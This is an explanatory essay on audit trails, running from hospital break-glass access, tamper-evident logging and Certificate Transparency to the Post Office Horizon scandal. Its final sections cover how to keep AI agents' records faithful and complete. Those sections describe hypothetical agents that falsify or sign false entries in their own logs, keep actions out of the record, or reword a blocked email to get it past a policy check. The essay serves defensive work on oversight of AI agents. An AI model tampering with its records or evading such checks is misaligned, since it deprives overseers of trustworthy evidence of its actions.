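# Audit trails as after-the-fact safeguards: how detection corrects errors and deters misuse

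## Checking actions before or after they happen

An audit trail is a record an organisation keeps of who or what took each action, in time order, so that someone else can check it later. Hospitals keep one for patient files, banks for payments, and software firms for changes to their code. The record can simply document what happened. An organisation can also use it as the main safeguard, letting people act without asking first and relying on later review to correct errors and deter misuse.

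The standard example comes from medicine. A doctor is treating an unconscious patient from another practice and needs to know which drugs he takes, but he can't tell her or give consent. She is not on the other practice's list of staff who may open his file. A system that relies only on permissions blocks her request, and she treats him without the file. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011) describes an alternative called "break-glass" access, named after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm. The doctor enters her medical ID and a short description of the emergency, and the system logs both and gives her temporary access. Auditors review the log periodically, and a doctor who invented an emergency faces legal and professional consequences.

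The list of permitted staff is a form of prevention, which checks an action before it happens and blocks it if the rules do not allow it. Break-glass access is an after-the-fact safeguard, which lets the action happen and then relies on recording, review and response. The log is the audit trail. A violation is an action that breaks a stated rule, whether by mistake or on purpose. This doctor could do so by mistake if, in a hurry, she opened the file of a different patient with the same surname. She could also do so on purpose, by claiming an emergency to read about her former husband. When she requests access, the system has no information that would distinguish either case from a real emergency.

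Working systems combine checks before and after access. US certification criteria for health-record software include emergency access, but the regulation requires only that an identified set of users can get in during an emergency. The official guide to that criterion, *Emergency access* (2024), adds that such access should be an auditable event and that "emergency" can include ordinary care in which timely access becomes critical. A 2025 American Medical Association (AMA) leaflet, *Are restrictions requiring "break-the-glass" EHR functionality to access employees' patient records necessary*, describes current practice for electronic health records (EHRs). The user enters extra authentication details and a specific reason, and security or compliance staff monitor each access. Users therefore still face an identity check and a small obstacle before they get in. The AMA advises health systems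 not to put this obstacle in front of every employee's own medical record, because the extra step takes clinicians' time away from patients.

### Where the idea came from

Security engineers came to the general idea through a problem of scale. Dan Geer, then chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake, made the case in a speech. The journalist Jon Udell excerpted it in *ACLs don't scale, accountability does* (Udell, 2002), a title he took from the speech. An access control list (ACL) states who may do what to a resource. Together, these lists form a table with a row for each person and a column for each resource, and somebody has to decide every box. A firm with 1,000 employees and 10,000 files has ten million boxes, or forty million if both numbers double.

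*Access Control, Monoculture, and Accountability* (Udell, 2004) explains that this matters because a person has to decide every box in the table, and people who can decide are scarce. Logs grow as well, but storage and computing kept getting cheaper, which is why Geer called accountability "a log processing problem". Logging also lets an organisation put off judging an action until it has a reason to. Geer wanted to keep permission lists and use monitoring to cover the behaviour that nobody could economically permit or forbid in advance. By 2004 he also had a commercial interest in this approach, since his new company sold software that logged what employees did with their files. The arithmetic holds regardless, but it somewhat overstates the burden, because administrators sort people and files into groups and decide once per group. The computer scientist Butler Lampson (2015), in *Perspectives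 on Security*, credits this practice with keeping the table manageable.

Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues extended the idea from corporate files to personal data on the Web in *Information Accountability*, a 2007 technical report that became a magazine article in June 2008. The article opposes what it calls the "hide-it-or-lose-it" view of information, on which privacy is gone once the data are out. In its main example, Alice, the mother of a chronically ill child, buys books about the illness, searches for it online and joins a support group. An employer later rejects her, and she suspects that a background check marked her family as likely to have high health costs. On the hiding view, Alice should have read the bookshop's privacy policy. Weitzner and his co-authors place the harm in the employer's decision, so they want rules about how people may use information, and records that show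 whether they followed those rules.

*Information Accountability* cites American credit bureaus as a working precedent. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets the bureaus collect and analyse data with few limits, but restricts use of the results to purposes such as credit and employment. Consumers may see their own data. A lender who refuses a loan must justify the refusal by the specific entries behind it, and a bureau that fails to correct a false entry faces stiff penalties. The paper calls this regime a success over some forty years, but gives no figures for how many errors or abuses the process caught. The precedent therefore shows that such a system can run nationally for decades, but not how well it works.

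Lampson, who worked at Microsoft Research, named this approach retroactive security and put it in its most provocative form. *Retroactive Security* (Lampson, 2013) summarises a talk he gave several times from 2012 on. He argues that access control has failed and that security in the physical world mostly works after the event. For example, he says, burglars stay out of his house because they fear jail, and the financial system is safe mainly because banks can undo almost any transaction. An attendee's blog post about the 2012 talk, also titled *Retroactive Security* (2012), reports that the audience was somewhat astonished. When people asked about particular critical scenarios, it says, Lampson replied that retroactive security would not be perfect but would be better than the current situation.

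Lampson attributes the problems with access control more to behaviour than to technology. As he put it in 2015, its job is to say "No", which stops people from doing their work. They then loosen the controls, usually too far, and nobody notices until a disaster. He would keep access control but make it much coarser, and put the effort into authentication (establishing who is acting) and auditing. His burglar and bank examples are analogies, and he offers no measurements for either. They also illustrate two separate mechanisms, fear of punishment and the ability to undo actions, but the phrase "retroactive security" does not distinguish between them.

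### Four reasons why prevention falls short

Weitzner, Hendler and Feigenbaum, who all worked on the 2007 report, wrote about the subject again in 2011 with two colleagues. The paper with the doctor example above gives four reasons why prevention alone is inadequate.

Permission may depend on data that the person has not yet seen. Under the American doctrine of fair use, a researcher may copy a journal article for a few colleagues without the author's consent, but may not send it to the whole university. She has to read the article to decide how she wants to use it and whether that use needs consent. Software that keeps the text locked until she proves her entitlement therefore blocks lawful uses along with piracy. Feigenbaum and colleagues see the same difficulty in wiretapping, where an officer's need for a warrant can depend on the two parties' nationalities, which only the tapped data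 reveal. The copyright example is more persuasive, because a reader who looks at an article and decides not to copy it does the publisher little harm, while an officer who taps a line to learn whether he needed a warrant has already intruded on a private conversation.

Emergencies, like the doctor's, are another reason to check actions afterwards. In the paper's military example, a soldier with "secret" clearance needs a "top secret" document because his life is in danger. The rules permit an exception if a colleague with the higher clearance authorises it. But no access-control system can verify the danger by itself, so it denies access and the soldiers have to work around it. In the accountable version, the colleague grants temporary access, sees a warning that this is exceptional, and types a brief explanation for later auditors. A person still approves the access beforehand, so the audit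 trail replaces the machine's check of the reason.

In other cases nobody has settled the rule. When the paper appeared, people disagreed about what search engines and social networks may do with personal information and how long they may keep it, and they still do. A computer can enforce a rule in advance only if someone has written it down completely, which nobody can do before the norm exists. Records of actual use would at least let people work out good practice step by step and hold to account those whose conduct is clearly objectionable. The paper applies this approach to small matters too. Someone sends a friend a photo and asks him not to post it online. If he starts to upload it, the software reminds him of the request and warns him that the sender will hear of it. He can still go ahead, perhaps because he knows that she would approve of this particular site. A hard block would stop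 him even then, because it would follow the rough wording of her request.

The remaining reason to check actions afterwards is that checking each one beforehand can take too much work. Banks often don't verify the signatures on small cheques until a customer disputes one. Websites publish a file named robots.txt that lists the pages search engines should not index. Nothing enforces the request, but the site's access logs show which search engine ignored it, and the site can then bar that search engine or complain in public. For purchases, a confirmation email works well for each book but would be unbearable for each micropayment in an online game, where a warning above a spending limit makes more sense.

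Of the four, cost has changed most since 2011. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a check before each action, together with a protected log entry, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in tests on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. Where a machine can apply the rule, checking every action now adds little delay. Human judgement still takes time and attention. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic says that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that such review can become habitual. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and Anthropic published the figure to justify a default that interrupts users less, but people who approve nearly every request may well have stopped reading them.

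All four reasons count against relying on prevention alone, but they do not show that review afterwards is enough. Feigenbaum and her colleagues present accountability as a complement to prevention and do not expect it to solve the privacy problem by itself. They also note that nobody wants an employer or a website to record and examine every mouse click, yet it is unclear how anyone could prove compliance without such a record. *Information Accountability* has the same tension, since it calls for more transparent records but also warns that people who feel constantly watched avoid controversial reading and associating with certain people.

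### The argument in steps

One could claim that detection, if it is certain enough, can substitute for prevention. This is a stronger claim than any of these authors made, and it needs five premises.

1. The record is faithful: its entries were true when someone or something wrote them, and nobody has changed them since.
2. The record is complete: it contains every action the rules apply to, with the details needed to judge it.
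3. Someone reads the record and recognises violations in time.
4. For correction: someone can put the harm right.
5. For deterrence: someone can impose a sanction on the actor, and the actor responds to that prospect.

Correction means restoring the earlier state, compensating for the harm, or repairing the cause so that the error does not recur. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an actor for a violation. Deterrence occurs when an actor refrains from a violation because it expects to be worse off for committing it. Feigenbaum and her colleagues formally define "worse off". Correction and deterrence both require a record and someone to read it, but their other requirements differ.

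Suppose the doctor types a penicillin allergy into the wrong patient's file. A reviewer who spots the entry can remove it and warn the staff who relied on it. The threat of a sanction would have done little to prevent the mistake, because she didn't make it on purpose. Now suppose she reads her former husband's file under a false claim of emergency. No reviewer can make her forget what she read, so the safeguard could only have protected him by deterring her beforehand. In *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, Lampson (2006) lists these two kinds of protection as separate defensive strategies, "recover" and "punish." Recovering means undoing the damage, which helps when someone has altered or destroyed data but not when a secret is out. Punishing means catching and prosecuting the offender, which requires someone with the power to do so. Lampson observed that national-security systems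 face attackers whom no police force or court can reach.

"In time" also means something different for correction and deterrence. For correction, the reviewer must find the wrong allergy before another doctor relies on it to prescribe. For deterrence, the hospital must find the false emergency while it can still discipline the doctor. Reviewers correct errors by finding them, but they deter misuse only when staff expect them to find it. A hospital whose staff don't know about its excellent auditors will therefore correct many errors but deter almost no one.

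None of the originators promised certainty. Lampson conceded that his scheme would be imperfect, and Weitzner and his colleagues rejected perfect compliance as a standard for judging laws. A modest chance of prison may be enough to deter a burglar. But detection has to be more reliable than that to replace prevention, because a working preventive control would have stopped every violation that reviewers miss.

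A violation is detectable if the record contains enough to find it when someone looks. Guaranteed detection means that every violation is certain to be found within a stated time, which also requires someone to check the record. Nian and colleagues draw a similar line for AI agents. They use "auditability" for a system's capacity to produce and preserve trustworthy evidence, and "auditing" for the process of reconstructing and judging behaviour from that evidence. On their definition, a system can count as auditable even if violations take a long time to come to light. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, then writes and sends an email. The company learns that the email disclosed something it should not have only when the recipient reports it the next day. A good log would let the company establish what the agent did, but the recipient was the one who noticed the problem.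 The break-glass log has the same gap. If auditors read it once a year, a false emergency is detectable as soon as the doctor opens the file but may go undetected for the next twelve months.

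## What makes a record faithful

A faithful record must be true when it is written and unchanged afterwards, but a log can meet the second condition without the first. If a doctor invents an emergency to open a restricted file, the break-glass log correctly shows that she opened it at 11:40, but it also contains the false reason she typed. Protecting the entry from later changes preserves her lie along with the time of access.

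Cryptography helps only against later changes to a record. It can make a log tamper-evident, so a reader can notice a change even if nothing prevented it. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, points out that no cryptographic method can keep someone from deleting entries. That takes a medium that cannot be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who wrote about tracking an intruder through computer networks, attached a printer to a machine for this purpose.

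### Linking entries with hashes

Tamper-evident logs generally rely on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. In a hash chain, the system hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. Here is a three-entry log, with invented four-character hashes for readability:

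| Entry | Text | Input to the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10, Dr Shah opens file 201 | text 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:40, Dr Reed opens file 358 | 7c1e + text 2 | b392 |
| 3 | 15:05, Dr Cole opens file 117 | b392 + text 3 | 40da |

Suppose Dr Reed gets into the log and changes her name in entry 2 to Dr Shah's. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 5f08, which doesn't match the stored b392. Dr Reed can overwrite b392 with 5f08, but then entry 3 fails the same check, because its hash depends on the entry before it and now comes out as e617 instead of 40da. She has to replace that hash too, and in a longer log, every hash after it.

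A keeper who controls an entire hash-chained log can alter an entry, recompute everything after it, and end up with a log that passes every internal check, because the hash function is public and the chain contains no secret. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a median of 48 microseconds to record one action in a chained log on a single desktop-class machine. At that speed, a keeper could recompute a million entries in under a minute.

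The log's keeper must therefore give the latest hash to someone else. If the hospital sends 40da to an outside auditor at the end of the day, the auditor will see that it doesn't match e617, the last hash in Dr Reed's rewritten log. The auditor doesn't need any patient data to do this. But a single hash shows only that something changed. To find out which entry changed and what it originally contained, the auditor needs an older copy of the log.

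Entries written since the last lodged hash can still be rewritten, so the keeper has to choose how often to lodge one. Bindschaedler and his co-authors put hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers hold and nobody can readily rewrite. For a system that takes one action per second, lodging a hash every 100 actions leaves up to 100 seconds of entries exposed and, they estimate, costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-fee network. Lodging one every ten actions cuts the exposed period to ten seconds and raises the cost to about $23, or to $68,850 on Ethereum's main network. These figures depend on assumed fees and currency prices, but they suggest that frequent lodging need not be expensive on a low-fee network.

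### Signing keys that change with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey studied machines that cannot constantly send their logs somewhere safe. One of their examples is an electronic wallet that contacts its bank only now and then. An intruder may take over the wallet between two contacts, and the bank wants to know afterwards whether he changed the log entries made before he got in.

In their scheme, the wallet and the bank start with a shared secret key, A₀. For each new entry, the wallet extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code over the latest hash. Nobody can compute this code without the key. The wallet then hashes the key to produce the next one, and destroys the old key:

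A₁ = H(A₀), A₂ = H(A₁), A₃ = H(A₂), and so on.

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. To falsify entry 300 he would need A₃₀₀, and nobody knows how to run the hash function backwards. Cryptographers call this forward security. The bank still has A₀, so it can hash forwards to any key it needs and check every code. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) credits Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining forward security for audit logs and proposing a similar scheme. In both schemes the checker needs the secret key and could therefore forge entries itself. Jason Holt later adapted the idea to public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can produce.

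Forward security does not protect entries written after the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey note that from then on, the intruder can make the machine write anything and authenticate it with valid keys. In a mailing-list message reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey repeated the caveat that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

Checking only the latest code can miss tampering with earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey let a partly trusted reviewer verify a log by sending only the latest hash and its code to the bank, reasoning that a correct code on that hash confirms everything before it. Ma and Tsudik found a gap in this reasoning. Suppose the bank already holds entries 1 to 100 and an intruder arrives at entry 150. He rewrites the text and hashes of entries 101 to 149, which he can do without any key, and then authenticates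 the new latest hash with the key he has just found. The reviewer's check succeeds, so the reviewer works from a false history until the bank receives the full log, checks the code on each entry, and finds that the old codes on entries 101 to 149 no longer match.

### Proofs for logs too long to read

Checking one entry in a long hash-chained log is cumbersome because the checker has to follow the chain link by link. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach considered a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event belongs to the log could take an 800 MB file with a hash chain, compared with 3 KB in their prototype.

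A Merkle tree combines the hashes of log entries in pairs. For a log of four entries, the system hashes each entry, then hashes the first two results together and the last two results together, and finally hashes those two values into one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The log's keeper signs the root and publishes it.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper gives the auditor an inclusion proof, which consists of the entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines it with the hash of entry 4, combines the result with the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and checks that the final hash equals the published root. An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a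 proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log of two million entries needs one more hash. Crosby and Wallach's proofs can contain up to twice as many hashes as the tree has levels, because they also include the path to the newest entry.

An inclusion proof doesn't show that the log of today still contains the log of last week. For this the auditor asks for a consistency proof, which connects an old root to a new one. In Crosby and Wallach's example, the log has grown from three entries to seven. The keeper supplies five hashes:

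- one for entries 1 and 2 combined
- one for entry 3
- one for entry 4
- one for entries 5 and 6 combined
- one for entry 7

The auditor computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the roots the keeper signed, the auditor knows that the first three entries are the same in both versions, without having seen any of those entries.

Crosby and Wallach's design is for a keeper whom nobody trusts, which is a harder case than an honest machine that an intruder later captures. The design still needs at least one honest auditor, and every published root must have some chance of being checked by one, because a keeper who knows that a particular root won't be checked can tamper with the entries behind it.

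### Shortened logs and double logs

An intruder can often hide his actions by cutting off the end of a log, because the entries that incriminate him are usually the newest. If he removes the last ten of 100 entries, the remaining 90 still form a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik showed that the schemes by Schneier and Kelsey, Bellare and Yee, and Holt fail to detect this removal while the log is still open if the checker doesn't know how many entries to expect. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme does protect a finished log. The machine writes a special closing entry and then destroys the last key, so an intruder who arrives later cannot forge an earlier ending.

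For open logs, Ma and Tsudik proposed folding the authentication code of each new entry into a single running code and erasing the individual ones. An intruder who deletes the last ten entries cannot remove their codes from the running code, so the shortened log no longer matches it. A simpler defence is to have an outsider hold the number of entries as well as the latest hash.

Bindschaedler and his co-authors altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the changes. It missed the one to the last entry because no later entry existed to reveal it. The 90% detection rate depends on which positions they chose, since the chain alone would always miss an intruder who removed only the last entry. When the system also grouped entries into Merkle trees and compared them with the committed hashes, it caught all ten changes.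 They add that detecting a shortened log after a real takeover requires a copy that the intruder cannot reach.

A dishonest keeper can also maintain two logs. A hospital could show its regulator a version without Dr Reed's access and show the patient a version with it. Both have valid chains, signatures and inclusion proofs, so neither reader can detect the fraud alone. They have to compare roots, or the keeper has to publish each root where everyone sees the same one. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers share the roots they receive with one another, and mention newspapers as a place to publish them. Once an auditor holds roots from both versions, the keeper cannot supply a consistency proof between them. In the simulated tests, chains and trees alone detected none of the ten double logs, while comparison with the roots on the blockchain detected all ten.

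### Certificate Transparency

Website certificates are the best-known working example. When a browser connects to google.com, it checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached Google and not an impostor. The certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and technically almost any of them can issue one for any site, so one careless or compromised authority can endanger every website.

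In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of forged certificates, including one for google.com. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the forgeries it found, but missed the Google certificate and did not warn the public. The certificate was discovered in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated and identified about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, that had encountered the false certificate. It also found that DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers the intruder controlled and that someone had tampered with them, so a lack of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went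 bankrupt in September.

The Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper published Certificate Transparency, a design for public certificate logs, in 2013. A certificate authority submits each certificate to several logs, which anyone can read. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a set time. The website presents these timestamps along with its certificate. Chrome began to require them for a premium class of certificates in 2015 and for all new publicly trusted certificates in April 2018. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but Chrome accepts it only if it has been submitted to the logs, where the site's owner can find it.

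The logs are Merkle trees, and the checks on their operators are the ones described above. Laurie explains in a draft of the later standard that readers can compare roots and consistency proofs to expose an operator who shows them different logs. The published drafts of the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) add a use for the timestamps. Anyone who has seen one can later demand an inclusion proof, and an operator who cannot supply it has broken the promise. Browsers make this check later so that a slow network doesn't delay the page, which means they briefly rely on a promise that nobody has verified.

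In September 2015 Google noticed in the logs that Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec explained that employees had created it for an internal test, fired some of those employees, and reported 23 such certificates. Google soon found more in the logs, and Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016, well before it required this of other authorities.

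In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found further improper certificates in the logs. Google's investigation then grew to cover at least 30,000 certificates that other companies had issued on Symantec's behalf. Symantec disputed this count and accepted only 127 as wrongly issued. Google said Symantec had not supervised its partners well enough to vouch for the rest. Google and Mozilla stopped trusting Symantec's existing certificates in stages during 2018. Symantec had by then sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

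The two cases suggest that public logs shorten the time to discovery. The forged Google certificate of 2011 circulated for about seven weeks, while Google reported the Thawte certificate within days. But the comparison is loose. The Thawte certificate was a test, and Google had no evidence that anyone had misused it. Google also employs people who watch the logs, unlike the owner of a small shop. Many of the test certificates that Symantec later admitted to issuing had gone unnoticed until it searched its own records.

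Most audit trails describe events that happened elsewhere, such as cash going into a till, and the hardest part of keeping them faithful is making sure the description is right. Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because its log contains the certificates themselves, the same documents a browser would accept. Even a false certificate for google.com is an authentic record of what Thawte signed.

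### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, a computerised accounting system supplied and run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

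Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters had little chance of producing it because Fujitsu held the relevant technical records. Fujitsu's witnesses also told courts about the controls that protected Horizon's archived data, but those controls did not show that the data had been right to begin with.

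In 2019 the High Court examined the Horizon system in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, a case brought by 555 claimants led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and he described the version in use until 2010 as "not remotely robust". One of the bugs affected the branch at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. When the subpostmaster tried to register a cash transfer of £8,000, the screen did not advance, and repeated key presses made Horizon record the transfer four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 that did not exist.

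Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could do this. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that colleagues sometimes inserted transactions through a branch's own counter, so that they looked like the subpostmaster's work. Such entries seriously undermine an audit trail because they name the wrong person.

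The public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the earlier version of Horizon could produce errors, while the organisation maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". The volume deals mainly with the harm people suffered and with compensation. It reports that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Parliament had already passed an Act in May 2024 that quashed most of the convictions, without waiting for the courts to hear each appeal.

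A hash chain would have solved only part of this. If each branch had kept the latest hash every evening, Fujitsu could not have changed the previous day's transactions without detection. But a transaction inserted remotely and treated as new would have entered the chain like any other. At Dalmellington, the chain would have included all four copies of the transfer, and all four would have passed an auditor's check. The chain might even have made matters worse, because a court that learns nobody altered a record may take that as evidence that the record is right. An independent source, such as the delivery papers for the cash, would have been more useful to the accused. Fujitsu's internal log of known errors would also have helped, but defendants generally did not see it.

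### Keeping the record out of an AI agent's reach

An AI agent that can run commands and change files may be able to change its own log. If the log and its signing key are on a machine that the agent controls, the agent already has the access that Schneier and Kelsey's intruder gets only by breaking in. It can write a false entry and sign it correctly, or falsify the transcript of its session. Forward security helps little, because it protects only the entries written before the machine was compromised, and an agent may misbehave from its first action. The program that writes and signs the record must therefore run where the agent cannot change it, read its key or edit the stored entries.

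The designs published in 2026 differ in how far they follow this rule. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), submitted to the IETF in March, proposes a logging format that links an agent's records in a SHA-256 hash chain and optionally has the agent sign each record with its own private key. Whoever stores the records cannot alter a signed entry unnoticed, but the agent can still sign a false entry, and the signature will be valid. Sharif also recommends storing a final hash of each session in a separate system that only accepts additions. This dates the agent's account and fixes its content, but the agent still writes the account.

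The same proposal has to deal with European privacy law, which lets people ask an organisation to erase their data. Sharif replaces an erased record with a marker that keeps the original record's hash, so software checking the chain can accept the gap. A reader can see that the keeper removed something, and when, but has to take the keeper's word for the reason. A keeper could use the same marker to remove an embarrassing entry.

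Halo-record, a small open-source program by Brian Kuan, runs inside the agent and records its tool calls, data access and approvals. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, says its main purpose is to let a software vendor's customers check what the vendor's agent did with their data. A vendor who alone holds the log could delete a day's entries and recompute the remaining hashes, so an outside witness has to keep the record count and the latest hash. Kuan has a commercial interest in this point because he plans to fund the project by running such a witness service, but the point is correct. The witness can catch a vendor who rewrites the log later, but it can't help if the agent interferes with the recorder before an entry is written.

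Agent Flight Recorder intercepts each tool call and records what the agent proposed, which rules applied, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. This is more useful than the agent's own summary because the recorder stores the proposed and executed commands separately. But Bindschaedler and his co-authors, like Schneier and Kelsey, accept that nobody can trust new entries once someone has taken over the host computer. As future work, they suggest running the gateway between the agent and its tools in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A customer could then check that the gateway was the published version without having to trust the operator, although a stolen hardware key would still defeat this check.

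*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual proposal to the IETF, states the rule most clearly. Its design treats the agent as untrusted and stores audit records separately from it. The user's software records the request, the agent records its decisions, and each tool or outside service records the command as it arrived. If an agent reports that it created one calendar entry but the calendar service recorded ten, an auditor can compare the two accounts. Subpostmasters had no such second account. For important actions, the auditing service also registers the record in a public log similar to those used for Certificate Transparency, so nobody can later deny that the record existed.

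Kuehlewind and Birkholz distinguish this log from evidence about the recording software, which they call attestation. The log shows that a record existed at a certain time, and attestation shows what program produced it and how that program was set up. Neither shows that the program was free of bugs, so a faulty service could still submit a false record with flawless evidence of its origin. Comparing the record with those from other parties may reveal the fault, unless they all copied the same mistake.

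So far this architecture is only a proposal, with sample records but no test of a working system. It does not solve two cases that matter for any dispute. An outside service may refuse to record what the agent did to it, so the auditor has only the agent's account. One operator may also control the agent, the services and the audit store, and make all their records agree.

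## What makes a record complete

A log can pass every integrity check and still lack the action an auditor is looking for. The rules determine which actions a complete record must contain and in how much detail. The hospital log in the previous section gives a time, a doctor and a file number for each access. An auditor can use it to check a rule against opening files at night, but not a rule that doctors may open only their own patients' files, because it does not show who was treating whom. The hospital would have to add that information to the log or compare the log with its appointment list.

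Microsoft's office software has the same kind of limit. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, explains in a blog post, *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, that Microsoft designed the general audit log to record only metadata about Copilot, its AI assistant, and not the prompts people type or the answers they get. Metadata is enough to check compliance with a rule about who may use Copilot, but to check whether someone broke a rule against pasting patients' names into a prompt, an investigator has to retrieve the text through a separate Microsoft tool.

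A hash chain can't reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose Dr Cole reads file 358 through a reporting program that does not write to the log. The log still has three entries, every hash matches, and an outside auditor who holds the latest hash and the entry count finds both correct.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues set out what an auditor needs from the record of an AI agent. They start from the verdict the auditor wants to reach, which names the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part needs its own kind of information, which gives five dimensions:

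| Dimension | The auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a database query but not its text or result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email but not the blocked attempt before it |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that gave it the task |
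| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with database access can edit the log unnoticed |

Evidence integrity is the protection against later changes that hash chains and signatures provide. The other four concern what the record contains.

The paper measures action recoverability in two ways, because a log can omit whole actions or details about them. Action coverage rate is the share of actions recorded, and record fidelity is the share of necessary fields kept, averaged over recorded actions only. Suppose an agent makes ten database queries, and an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each one: the caller, the time, the query text and the result. A log that lists all ten queries but keeps only the caller and the time has a coverage rate of 10/10 and a fidelity of 2/4. A log that keeps all four fields but for only five of the queries has a coverage rate of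 5/10 and a fidelity of 4/4. Both logs hold 20 of the 40 fields, but the auditor can't tell from the first what any query did, or from the second that the other five queries happened.

Lifecycle coverage concerns phases of work such as retries, approvals and handovers. In the email example from the first section, the log might show what the agent read and sent but omit that it first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or reworded a forbidden one to get it past the check. The paper measures both the share of phases the log covers and the amount of work in the missing ones, since a log that covers nine phases out of ten may lack one step or a thousand.

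Nian and colleagues argue that all five dimensions are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. They concede that they have no formal proof that the five are sufficient, and they do not say how high a score should be. The right threshold depends partly on why actions are missing. If a faulty network connection loses 1% of entries at random, the other 99% still show well how the agent behaves. But if the agent can choose which 1% to keep out of the log, the score is very weak evidence about misuse.

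### How one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

Consider a company whose agent may use a payment tool only with a manager's prior approval. Its log looks like this:

| Time | Agent | Action | Details | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | invoice-agent | read file | invoice 88 | success |
| 10:05 | invoice-agent | make payment | £4,000 to Norton Ltd | success |

The log has no field for approvals and no separate approval entries. The manager may have clicked "approve" at 10:04, or the agent may never have asked. Both histories produce the same log, so nobody can tell from it which one happened. A year's worth of payments would not help, because each would have the same gap.

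Nian and colleagues state the general proposition that an auditor can decide whether an agent complied with a rule only if the auditor can recover every field the rule requires from the entries that bear on it. Here, those fields are the tool's name, the time of the call, the approval and the time of the approval. If any of them is missing from all those entries, the result is "undecidable", which the paper writes as ⊥, rather than "comply" or "violate".

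The proof is short because it follows directly from the definition of decidability, and the paper says the result is not deep. It still matters, because whoever designs the log format determines, before the agent acts, which rules an auditor can check. The definition of decidability is a little stricter than a sensible auditor would be. If the company lets its agent make payments below £100 without approval, a £50 payment complies whether or not anyone approved it, so an auditor can check it without the missing approval field.

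The company could fix its log by adding an entry for each approval, but the entry has to identify the manager, the time and the exact payment. If it recorded only a "yes", the manager could approve £400 at 10:04, the agent could pay £4,000 at 10:05, and the log would show a payment with prior approval.

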